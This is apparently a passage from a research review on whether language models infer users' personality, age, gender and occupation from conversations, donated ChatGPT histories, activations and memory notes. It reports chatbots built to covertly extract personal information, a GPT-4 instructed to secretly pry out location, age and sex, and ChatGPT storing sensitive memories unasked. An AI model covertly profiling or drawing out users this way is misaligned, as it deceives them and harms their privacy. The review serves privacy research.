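An experiment with chatbots also found little benefit from longer conversations. In *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had 42 students at a Chinese university play the Prisoner's Dilemma with five chatbots, each with a different personality. In this game, each player can gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Students played six rounds with each chatbot and could talk to it freely before every decision.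 Six language models then rated the students' personalities, using between one and six rounds of conversation.

The researchers measured the average distance between these ratings and the students' scores on a 44-item questionnaire. Ratings based on one or two rounds were usually at least as accurate as those based on six. GPT-4.1's average error stayed at .65 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from .65 after one round to .72 after six. Four psychology doctoral students who rated the same conversations also tended to be less accurate with more rounds. Openness was a partial exception, because some models rated it more accurately with more text.

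This result is less informative than it seems. The students were so similar that giving everyone the group average would have produced an error of about .45, assuming roughly normal scores, while the lowest average error of any model was .62. More conversation may have led the models to give more extreme ratings, which increases this kind of error even if they become better at ranking people. The study reports no correlations, so readers cannot tell whether the models' ranking improved.

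None of these tests covers months of conversations about work, health and family, which would contain more varied evidence than a long interview or a repeated game. Donated chat histories provide a more direct test.

### Chatbots that openly assess personality

Some developers want to replace questionnaires with conversations, for example in hiring or dating services. Users know they are being assessed, and the chatbot can ask whichever questions are most useful.

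Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people each hold 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each chat began with an everyday question, such as what the person had needed to get done that week, and the participant could send up to ten messages. A second model then read all 20 of a person's chats and estimated their Big Five personality traits. The correlations between these estimates and scores on a 50-item questionnaire averaged .46, ranging from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion.

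That average is almost the same as the .443 that GPT-4 achieved covertly in 15 messages. But the estimates are very imprecise because there were only 33 participants. The 95% interval runs from about .30 to .77 for extraversion and from about .04 to .64 for agreeableness.

The study describes the chat and questionnaire scores as equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because their averages did not differ significantly. In such a small sample, a real difference could easily go undetected, and two methods can have the same average while ranking people differently. Participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so they found the chatbot's description believable. That is useful for a commercial product but is weak evidence that the description was correct.

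Job applicants have a reason to present themselves well. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) studied 159 job candidates and other professionals in Serbia and Montenegro. The chatbot asked one open question about each narrower aspect of a trait. Its scores for extraversion and conscientiousness agreed reasonably well with those from a questionnaire, but its scores for the other three traits did not.

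People's tendency to give socially desirable answers affected the chatbot's scores less than the questionnaire's. The low agreement between the two may therefore be partly due to candidates exaggerating their virtues on the questionnaire. But the chatbot's scores also failed to predict real-world outcomes, so there is no evidence that they were more accurate. In an earlier study of undergraduates, chatbot scores did improve predictions of students' grades and of how well their peers thought they had adjusted to college.

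### Whether users notice that a chatbot is drawing them out

Participants in the GPT-4 experiment did not seem to mind the covert assessment. On a seven-point scale, they rated the assessing chatbot at 5.8 for pleasantness, compared with 6.0 for the version that tried to get to know them and 5.6 for the plain assistant. Ratings of the first two did not differ systematically on any of the six questions about the conversation. The plain assistant scored higher only on the quality of its answers.

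Users therefore cannot rely on discomfort to tell them that a chatbot is assessing them. The survey never asked participants whether they suspected an assessment, so the ratings do not prove that nobody noticed. Participants had also come to chat with an unfamiliar chatbot for a study, where personal questions are normal. The same questions might seem stranger from an assistant asked to fix a spreadsheet.

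Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). They randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to one of three kinds built to collect personal information. All three kinds collected significantly more than the ordinary chatbots, and more than 90% of the people who talked to these three kinds disclosed something personal. In a separate comparison, only 24% did so when a form offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details.

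The two kinds of chatbot that asked for information most openly collected the most, but users saw them as a greater privacy risk and were more likely to give them false or incomplete details. The third kind was more sympathetic and collected less. Users trusted it about as much as an ordinary chatbot and rarely reported lying to it.

Zhan and colleagues checked some of these reports against Prolific's demographic records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two more direct kinds of chatbot, four to the sympathetic kind and three to an ordinary chatbot. The amount of information a chatbot collects is therefore a poor measure of how much it has learned about its users.

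Job titles were among the six most commonly disclosed items. A chatbot that can get users to state their occupation does not need to infer it, so elicitation may threaten the privacy of this information more than inference from ordinary requests does. The experiment counted only what people said about themselves and did not test inference.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that 84 participants in China did not notice that a chatbot was eliciting private information, and rated it as more empathetic and trustworthy. *Disclose with Care* (2026) used a chatbot to interview 188 people about a sensitive topic and confirmed that oversharing is common in such interviews.

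### Simulated users

Some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models. This avoids collecting private information from real people, and the researchers know the correct answers because they wrote or selected the profiles.

Staab and colleagues considered it ethically problematic to test a prying chatbot on real people, so they used GPT-4 for both sides of the conversation. One copy played the chatbot and was secretly instructed to find out the user's location, age and sex. The other played the user and was instructed not to reveal them. In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was correct 59.2% of the time. Accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. Random guesses about sex would be right about half the time. The experiment did not cover occupation or personality.

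Staab and colleagues argue that their simulated users were realistic because these results were similar to GPT-4's accuracy on real Reddit profiles, but the similarity is loose. On Reddit, GPT-4 got 78% to 98% of labels right for the same three attributes, and 69% of the hardest labels across all attributes. The simulated users were partly based on examples from that hardest group, so 69% is the fairer comparison. Even a perfect match would not show that real people would answer a prying chatbot's questions as the simulated users did.

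A more recent simulation, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), did include occupation. It used 240 profiles from a national US health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to treat personal information as private, played each person seeking support, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

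GPT-5.4 inferred an average of nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. These first guesses recovered about 33% of a profile, or 41% if any of its three guesses counted. It inferred an occupation in 45% of conversations, and its first guess was right in 64.8% of those, so it correctly identified the occupation of about 29% of the simulated people. These figures include facts that a simulated user stated outright, because the study did not separate them from facts that GPT-5.4 had to infer.

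Longer conversations revealed only a little more about the users. The simulated users sent between 6 and 34 messages, and the number of messages correlated with the number of inferred attributes at .20. In a collection of real counselling transcripts, the correlation was .25. Much of what could be inferred was apparently available early on. However, a single conversation tends to stay on one problem, so these results are weak evidence of how much a user reveals over many conversations on different subjects.

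Wang and colleagues also used the counselling transcripts to check how realistic their simulation was. GPT-5.4 could infer almost the same number of attributes from the simulated conversations (9.0) as from the real ones (9.1), but the attributes themselves were different.

| Attribute | Inferred in simulated conversations | Inferred in real counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
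| Occupation | 45% | 26% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The simulated users talked more about their symptoms, while real clients revealed more about their age and sex, often in passing. If GPT-5.4 found evidence of an occupation as rarely as in the real transcripts and remained equally accurate, it would identify about 17% of occupations instead of 29%. The simulated users' emotions also changed much less during a conversation than real clients' did. Counselling with a human is an imperfect comparison for talking to a chatbot, but the differences show that a simulation can match the total amount of information people reveal while misrepresenting what they reveal.

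Simulated users cannot show whether real people would become suspicious, lie or leave, all of which affected the results in the human experiments. They would be even less suitable for measuring how accurately a model infers personality. A language model that plays an anxious user produces text that resembles common descriptions of anxious people, and a second model will probably recognise the anxiety because it learned from similar descriptions. A real anxious person might write differently or only ask for help with a spreadsheet.

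## Studies of real users' donated chat histories

ChatGPT users can download their complete conversation history, and some have given theirs to researchers. These logs show what people write for their own purposes over months or years. One team used them to train personality classifiers, which did better than chance for some traits and topics. Another team removed some of what users had said about themselves and asked a language model to infer their country, gender and age. The model did well on country, moderately well on gender and poorly on age. Neither team tested occupation, although the logs contain many messages about work.

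### Personality classifiers trained on 668 people's chats

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, an average of about 93 each. According to Desmarais's Euronews article, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the users lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard Big Five test.

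The researchers judged these users with a classifier they trained by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model of the kind that others had fine-tuned on student essays. They did not ask a chatbot to judge the users, despite what the study's title suggests. The results therefore show what a company could learn if several hundred of its users had filled in a questionnaire, not what an assistant could infer on request.

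The classifiers sorted people into three classes on each trait, and in multiple cases they did better than random guessing. For extraversion, accuracy improved by 44% relative to the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. This does not mean 44 percentage points. It means that

accuracy = 1.44 × baseline

With three classes, random guessing is right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common class is right at least that often. The classifier's accuracy was therefore at least 48%, about 15 points above a one-third baseline. Desmarais gives 61% as the highest accuracy in the study. If that maximum applies here too, the baseline was at most 42% and the improvement at most 19 points.

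If a third of people fell into each class, in both the questionnaire and the predictions, and scores followed a bell curve, an accuracy of 48% would correspond to a correlation of roughly .47. That is far above the .09 for extraversion that Peters and colleagues found when people sent 15 messages to a plain assistant. Chats about relationships presumably reveal more about sociability than most requests do, but the researchers also chose to highlight this result. With five traits and several topics, the best result is usually partly due to luck.

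The 61% figure reported in the press is hard to interpret without its baseline. News reports also differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Both could be right if one ranks traits by accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline, since accuracy can be high with almost no improvement when most users fall into the same class for a trait.

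### A small test of a prompted model

Only one published study seems to have compared questionnaire scores with a prompted model's personality ratings based on months of ordinary ChatGPT use. In this very small study, *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh recruited 36 people who used ChatGPT for 12 weeks and answered a ten-question Big Five questionnaire in Persian. They then told GPT-4 to act as a psychologist and rate each person's personality from their messages.

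The correlations were .40 for neuroticism, .20 for openness, .17 for agreeableness, .14 for conscientiousness and .03 for extraversion. Their average, .19, is somewhat higher than the plain assistant's average in the experiment by Peters and colleagues. Only the correlation for neuroticism differed significantly from zero, with a 95% interval of about .08 to .65. Even if GPT-4 could not infer any of the five traits, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

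GPT-4 rated most people near the middle of each scale, so it overestimated low scorers and underestimated high scorers. Its ratings of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated with one another at up to .65, so people rated well on one trait tended to be rated well on the others. Eslami and colleagues report that GPT-4 was more accurate for conscientious people, but a sample of 36 is too small to establish such a difference.

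### Inferring country, gender and age

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The donors came from Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and stated their age, gender and country in a survey. The median donor had sent ChatGPT 427 messages, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of the same people.

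The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 and that anyone can run on their own computers. They first had it check each message separately for users identifying themselves, and removed the messages it flagged. They then gave the model each remaining history and asked for the user's age bracket, gender and country, with a short explanation before each answer.

The researchers compared Llama with a rule that always picks the most common answer and with XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost used word counts, writing style and topics, and was trained on data from other donors whose answers were known. The F1 scores in the table are weighted by class size.

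| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, commonest answer | .26 | .52 | .23 |
| F1, trained classifier | .52 | .64 | .48 |
| F1, Llama | .86 | .76 | .51 |
| Accuracy, commonest answer | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| Accuracy, Llama | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Llama's advantage in predicting gender looks smaller when measured by accuracy. A program that labeled everyone a man would be correct for 66% of these donors, only ten points below Llama. The gap is wider in F1 because such a program scores zero for women. On age, Llama's lead over the trained classifier is small enough to be due to chance.

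Llama did much better on country, even though it could name any country while the trained classifier chose from only four. Language must explain part of this success, since Brazilians often write in Portuguese and people in the other three countries rarely do.

Newer models may infer more from the same histories. When the researchers tested four open models on 100 donors' histories, accuracy on country rose from 68% for the smallest model to 83% for the largest, Llama 3.3. Accuracy rose from 62% to 76% on gender and from 38% to 51% on age.

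### What the filter left in the histories

Zaman and Garimella describe the filtered histories as free of all explicit self-disclosures, but they gave the filter much narrower instructions. They told Llama to flag messages in which users reveal their own demographics, and listed three kinds: age ("I am 25"), gender or family role ("As a mother"), and religion or background ("As an Indian"). The list does not include places or jobs, so a message such as "I teach maths at a school in Lahore" would not match any of the three, though Llama might have flagged it anyway.

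The researchers may have removed place names earlier, when they collected the histories, but their accounts differ. Zaman and Hoque write that a program replaced names, locations and phone numbers with generic placeholders. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a script that ran on the donor's computer and removed names and contact details. In their methods section, Zaman and Garimella present software for recognising names and places as part of the audit, not as a way to remove messages, but in their discussion they call it a filter.

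Whatever the procedure was, it probably missed a lot. Zaman and Hoque used Llama to search the same donors' conversations for health information. About 3,300 conversations named a particular hospital, clinic or doctor, and users regularly mentioned their age, gender or occupation to give context for a health question. Llama may have mistaken some placeholders for names. But Zaman and Hoque had a model replace cities and hospital names with invented ones before printing any examples, which suggests that some real ones remained.

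The F1 of .86 for country is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer where people live from text without place names. Someone who asks about rents in Lagos, for example, has nearly disclosed their country. The gender result is better evidence of inference because the filter targeted gender directly, but some nearly explicit clues could still get past it. The list does not cover mentions of a husband or boyfriend, and Brazilian women normally thank the assistant with "obrigada", while men write "obrigado".

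Zaman and Garimella used the same model, Llama, for filtering and guessing so that the guesses could not depend on knowledge unavailable to the filter. However, Llama was given single messages to filter and whole histories to guess from, so its guesses could combine clues that looked harmless separately. This supports the study's more modest conclusion that filtering messages one at a time does not prevent inference.

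### Whom the model got wrong

Llama's errors were spread very unevenly across groups. The table shows how often it was right about each group when given the earliest quarter of each history and when given all of it.

| Group | Users | Correct from first quarter | Correct from whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 90% | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 46% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 52% | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 57% | 51% |
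| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 38% | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| India | 456 | 85% | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 94% | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 66% | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41% | 53% |

Given users' full chat histories, Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed no one aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

The researchers read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found recurring stereotypes. The explanations linked questions about Linux, programming or finance to being male, technical skill or fluent English to the United States, and an interest in current software to a younger age bracket. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its guesses, but these stereotypes are consistent with Llama's errors. The users it misjudged included Nigerian and Pakistani technology workers and older users who asked about 3D modelling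 software.

Zaman and Garimella overstate one of these errors. They write that Llama classified roughly a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but in the final run Llama predicted the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times across donors from all four countries. Their precision figures imply that it also labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian. Many of these were presumably Pakistanis, whom a model could easily mistake for Indians without any stereotype about technology. Llama was still clearly biased towards the United States, which it predicted 98 times although none of the donors lived there.

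Llama's precision also depends on the mix of users. When Llama answered "male", it was right 79% of the time, partly because two thirds of the donors were men. With equal numbers of men and women and the same error rates, "male" would be right only 66% of the time and "female" 86%. An advertiser who relied on such guesses would miss half of the women, probably most often those in technical jobs.

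### How much history the model needed

To see how accuracy grows with more messages, the researchers had Llama guess from the first 5% of each history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole. For the median donor, 5% is about 21 messages. Accuracy on gender was already 73% with the first 5% and rose only to 76% with the whole history. Accuracy on country rose from 59% to 81%, and three quarters of that gain came in the first quarter of the history. Accuracy on age rose from 43% to 52%.

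Zaman and Garimella emphasise that Llama needed only the first 5% of the median user's chat history to guess gender or country correctly. They define this threshold as the point after which the guess stays correct, so the figure excludes everyone whom Llama got wrong in the end. It also includes men whom Llama may have called male by default. For half of the women whom it eventually identified as female, Llama needed at least 20% of their history.

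The median threshold for age was 70%, but a drop in accuracy at one step probably inflates it. Accuracy was 52% with 60% of the history, 43% with 65%, and 53% with 70%. If Llama guessed a donor's age wrong at the 65% step, that donor's threshold had to be at least 70%, even if earlier guesses were correct. The average threshold for age was 16% in the smaller group of Indian donors described below, compared with 54% in the main group. These figures are too unstable to be a good guide to how many messages a user can safely send.

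More text did not help with every group. Llama's accuracy on Brazilians fell from 94% to 81% as it read more, perhaps because some of them later wrote more in English. For women, using the full history instead of a quarter of it raised accuracy by only four points. The averaging formula in the previous section predicts such a small gain when a model keeps repeating the same mistake, such as classifying a female programmer as a man because she asks about code.

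The pattern may be different for personality. Desmarais and RBC-Ukraine both report that Cögendez and colleagues' classifiers became more accurate with longer chat histories, but neither says by how much.

### How often users write about their work

Zaman and Garimella also measured disclosure in the unfiltered set of 1.24 million messages from all 1,252 original donors. Llama classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information and assigned each of these to one of twenty categories.

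The largest category was job and education, with 25.1% of the flagged messages. This is about 108,000 messages, or nearly 9% of everything the donors wrote, and an average of 86 per donor. Lifestyle and habits (18.7%), mental state, personality and mood (11.6%), and location (11.0%) followed. Statements of age (1.5%) and gender (0.3%) were rare.

The 34.5% includes much that is not strictly disclosure. Llama was instructed to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them, unless they clearly say otherwise. Under that rule, a question about tax for freelancers could count as personal information even if the user is only curious. One published example is certainly a disclosure: a donor writes that they are studying for a computer science degree. Another, labelled as lifestyle, is a remark about blocking ads in a web browser.

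The job and education category also combines work with study. Many of the donors are college students, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that coursework was about as common as work in their conversations. A large part of the 108,000 messages may therefore be about studying. Users probably state their occupation often, but the audit does not show how many ever did.

The rate also varies a great deal between people or over time. The median donor reached their first flagged message after 14% of their history, which would be about 60 messages for someone who sent 427. If a third of each person's messages contained personal information at random, the first would usually appear by the second message. On average, 52% of a donor's flagged messages came in the first half of their history, so people did not become much more careful as they went on.

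Evidence of personality may be becoming more common in chat logs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the same donors' conversations by whether users were asking for information, delegating a task or expressing themselves. Between late 2022 and early 2026, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. If people now write more about their feelings, tests of classifiers on older logs may underestimate how much recent logs reveal.

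### Chat logs compared with search and video histories

Google has long held similar records about its users. For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. They asked Llama to guess the same attributes from each source, plus four more from the survey: religion, education, monthly income and vote in the 2024 national election. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

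| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | .54 | .44 | .49 | .39 |
| Gender | .88 | .90 | .89 | .86 |
| Religion | .71 | .75 | .83 | .72 |
| Education | .78 | .73 | .68 | .67 |
| Income | .56 | .62 | .55 | .51 |
| Vote | .52 | .46 | .43 | .29 |

ChatGPT logs gave the best results for age, education and vote, and search histories gave the best results for the other three attributes. Some of the differences were tiny. For example, Google searches did best on gender by correctly identifying about three more women out of 38. Religion was easiest to infer from YouTube searches because many users had looked for particular prayers and rituals, which comes close to stating a religion.

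These scores are harder to interpret than those for the full group because they have no baselines. For gender, a baseline can be calculated from the published numbers. Of the 212 donors, 174 were men, so always answering "male" would score .74. The score of .88 is therefore a moderate improvement over the baseline, although it looks much better than the full group's .76.

The .78 for education does not show that Llama could tell graduates from other people. Llama chose between three levels, the highest of which was a university degree or above. If 85% of these donors were graduates, always answering "graduate" would also score .78, and such a high share is possible among people who do paid tasks online.

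Income, the attribute closest to occupation in its practical uses, was hard for Llama to infer from every source. Zaman and Garimella examined its errors with Google searches. Llama put people with high incomes in a middle bracket when they searched for everyday things such as entertainment and directions. It overestimated the incomes of students who looked up expensive products or professional certificates. People also ask assistants about things they hope to afford or become, so chat logs probably produce similar errors.

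### The missing test of occupation

No published study appears to have asked a prompted model to name users' jobs from their complete chat histories and checked the answers against their real jobs. The closest is *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which concerns an observer who cannot read the conversations but can tell from network traffic which specialised AI tools someone uses. The study asked 49 people to rank the five custom versions of ChatGPT they used most, and inferred their occupations from these lists rather than from anything they wrote. It also created 3,306 virtual users from 551 occupations in a US government database. Medical workers were easier to identify among the real people than among the virtual ones, while clerks and service workers were harder. The accuracy for real users in any one occupational group is very uncertain, because the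 49 people were spread over several groups.

Researchers could run the missing test of occupation inference on donated logs if they also asked donors for their job titles. *Bowling with ChatGPT* collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people, who also answered a survey about themselves, so collecting such data is feasible. Researchers would have to measure accuracy separately for donors who state their job in a chat and those who never do.

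## What deployed assistants infer and store without being asked

In the studies of donated histories, researchers told a model to guess each user's age, gender or personality. Inferences about users can also arise without such a request, in a model's internal calculations while it answers, in the memory notes it writes for later conversations, or in classifiers that the provider runs over conversations. Researchers have examined the internal calculations mostly in small open models, and the memory notes in the accounts of 65 ChatGPT users. Outsiders find it much harder to observe a provider's classifiers, and the most recent information about them concerns how OpenAI chooses advertisements in ChatGPT.

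### Reading an attribute from a model's activations

A language model converts a conversation into lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it predicts the next word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody could find a user's gender in them by eye, but a simple classifier called a probe can. It usually has the form

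P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Researchers fit w and b to conversations in which they know the user's attribute, much as earlier teams fitted weights to word counts. If the probe can predict the attribute in new conversations, the activations contain information about it. The weights also define a direction along which activations differ between, for example, men and women.

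In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found such directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. Much of the same team had built a dashboard in 2024 for Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The dashboard used probes to display the chatbot's current estimates of those four attributes. Users could also change an estimate, for example by selecting a different education level, and the program then altered the activations to match.

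Probes can be extremely accurate when users introduce themselves in scripted text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gave each model a user's introduction followed by "I think the race of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute. A probe trained on the activations at that point reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers of every model.

Assistants can also infer a user's gender and class from a stated occupation. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each dialogue also mentioned somebody with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes learned to tell the user from other people. When users then mentioned only a job, the gender that the probes read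 from the models' activations closely followed the share of women in each US occupation, with rank correlations of .79 to .87 in three of the models. The class readings followed wages less closely (.40 to .70).

If a model associates nursing with women, a man who tells it he is a nurse would probably produce activations that a probe classifies as female. The error would come from that association, since he stated his job accurately.

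### Scripted users and real conversations

Few people introduce themselves to an assistant as these invented users do. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on stated attributes also work on more natural text. They used about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat and 31,000 prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The writers' attributes were unknown, so the team asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation. They averaged its answers across different orderings of the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter. The table shows F1 averaged over an attribute's possible values.

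| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attributes | Stated attributes | .99 | .98 | .98 |
| Stated attributes | Conversations and prompts | .43 | .39 | .40 |
| Conversations and prompts | Conversations and prompts | .70 | .72 | .70 |
| Conversations and prompts | Stated attributes | .72 | .58 | .65 |

The probes trained on stated attributes lost more than half of their F1. Part of the loss may come from the labels. The right answer in the scripted test was whatever the user had stated, while in the other test it was the model's own best guess, even if the conversation contained hardly any evidence. Either way, near-perfect results on scripted introductions are a poor guide to what a probe could infer from ordinary requests. The same caution applies to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's findings on occupations, which also relied on invented text.

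The scores of about .70 measure how well the probe's predictions match Llama's answers, not whether they are true of the user. If Llama answers that a user is a man and the probe predicts "man", Holmov and colleagues count a success even if the user is not a man. Their 13 attributes included education, income and political orientation but not occupation or the Big Five personality traits.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared information read from a language model's activations with facts about real users. The researchers trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about those activations, and applied it to conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had also completed a survey. The decoder identified gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly.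 The activations apparently contained slightly more information about gender than the model's answers did, but neither figure is high for an attribute with two common values.

The decoder was better at predicting which gender Llama would assign to the user. The researchers had Llama write an imaginary biography or obituary of the user, and the decoder's prediction matched the gender Llama used 73% of the time. Choi and colleagues tested occupation only on invented self-descriptions, which they had designed to make the job easy to infer.

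A model's assumptions about a user also depend on how researchers measure them. In Holmov and colleagues' data, the average user representation in all three models corresponded to a middle-income European man, though with low confidence. But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. A larger Llama model labelled as men nearly half of the women whose chat histories Zaman and Garimella studied. These results suggest that a model does not hold one fixed picture of each user.

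### Why a readable attribute need not affect the answer

A probe detects information that is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information. Suppose for simplicity that one part of the answer depends on the activations only through the sum c·h, where c is another list of weights. Moving the activations a distance α along the probe's direction w changes this sum to

c·(h + αw) = c·h + α(c·w)

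If c and w are at right angles, c·w is zero and the answer stays the same, however accurate the probe is. The same thing can happen in real models, which are more complex.

A probe may also detect something other than the attribute. Words such as "dose" and "drowsy" in the note about bed 4 would change the activations because the model uses them to write a sensible reply, so a probe for nurses could work by detecting medical vocabulary. In that case, the reply would also depend on the vocabulary, and it would be the same whether the user was a nurse, a student or a nurse's husband.

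Researchers therefore change the activations and see whether the output changes. Holmov and colleagues compressed each list of 4,096 activations into 128 numbers. They chose the compression so that adding these numbers to the activations of a second copy of the model, which had never seen the conversation, would make it give the same answers about the user. Probes read attributes slightly better from the original activations than from the compressed version. But when the team tried to change Llama's answers, for instance from "male" to "female", pushing the original activations in the appropriate direction worked 21% of the time, compared with 78% for the compressed version and 13% for a random push. Successful edits also changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

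Those answers were about the user, but most requests are about something else. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared film recommendations from five open models after conversations with and without hints of a user's race, gender or age. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none significantly. Of the 45 combinations of model and hint, 31 produced a significant change, so a hint about the user does not always have a detectable effect on the result.

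### Evidence from a commercial model

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. Anthropic researchers examined the company's own Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the researchers don't have to choose in advance which attributes to look for. Some descriptions named a user's gender or occupation when readers could infer it from the context.

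The method also exposed a mistaken inference. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. In one case, references to Russian appeared even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue. The team traced the problem to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

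This is unusually good evidence that an unprompted inference about a user can change an answer, although it comes from versions still in training. The descriptions often include invented details, so they need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims. They also warn that the describing model might infer things that the activation does not contain. A description that mentions a nurse could therefore reflect the describing model's inference from medical content.

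### What ChatGPT saves about its users

Memory notes are easier to study than activations because they are in plain language. ChatGPT saves a note when a user asks, but according to OpenAI's January 2026 guidance, it may also save useful information "without you needing to ask". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using data that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated.

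The exported data record each time ChatGPT used its memory tool. The researchers found 2,050 entries for 65 of the 80 people and traced each entry to the message that triggered it. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers searched the triggering messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This search misses requests phrased differently, and the terms they report are English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requested entries may therefore be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saved most entries without being asked.

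The team gave GPT-4o the definitions of personal data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and had it classify the entries. It marked 28% as personal data and 7% as in the specially protected categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. Two of the researchers also coded 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. The share that meets the legal definition is probably higher than 28%, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A note about someone's taste in music would arguably qualify if it is attached to their account.

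OpenAI states that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. About 140 entries fell into the protected categories, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to save information of any kind. Even if all of those requests concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT saved at least about 50 sensitive entries without a detected request. Health was the most common subject, and 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memory.

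### Psychological notes that are mostly about wishes

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state, such as emotions, beliefs and intentions, which they call psychological insights. It found at least one in 52% of entries. Its agreement with human coders was much better here, averaging 93%.

Most of the psychological entries (73%) recorded desires rather than personality traits. This category covers preferences and goals as well as wishes. Intentions appeared in 16% of entries and emotions in 14%, and some entries counted in more than one category. A typical published example is "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." A personality psychologist would not treat this as a measurement of conscientiousness, since both very disorganised and very disciplined people might want more self-control.

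Dash and colleagues similarly argue that ChatGPT mainly saves what a person is trying to do, which helps in later conversations, while an advertising platform can work with broad traits and interests. Still, some saved entries come close to describing a trait. One records a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions, which someone could use as evidence when estimating neuroticism.

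The audit found entries about economic identity in the assistant's memory for 62% of participants. Many of these entries probably record occupations, but the audit did not count occupations separately.

### How many notes are inferences

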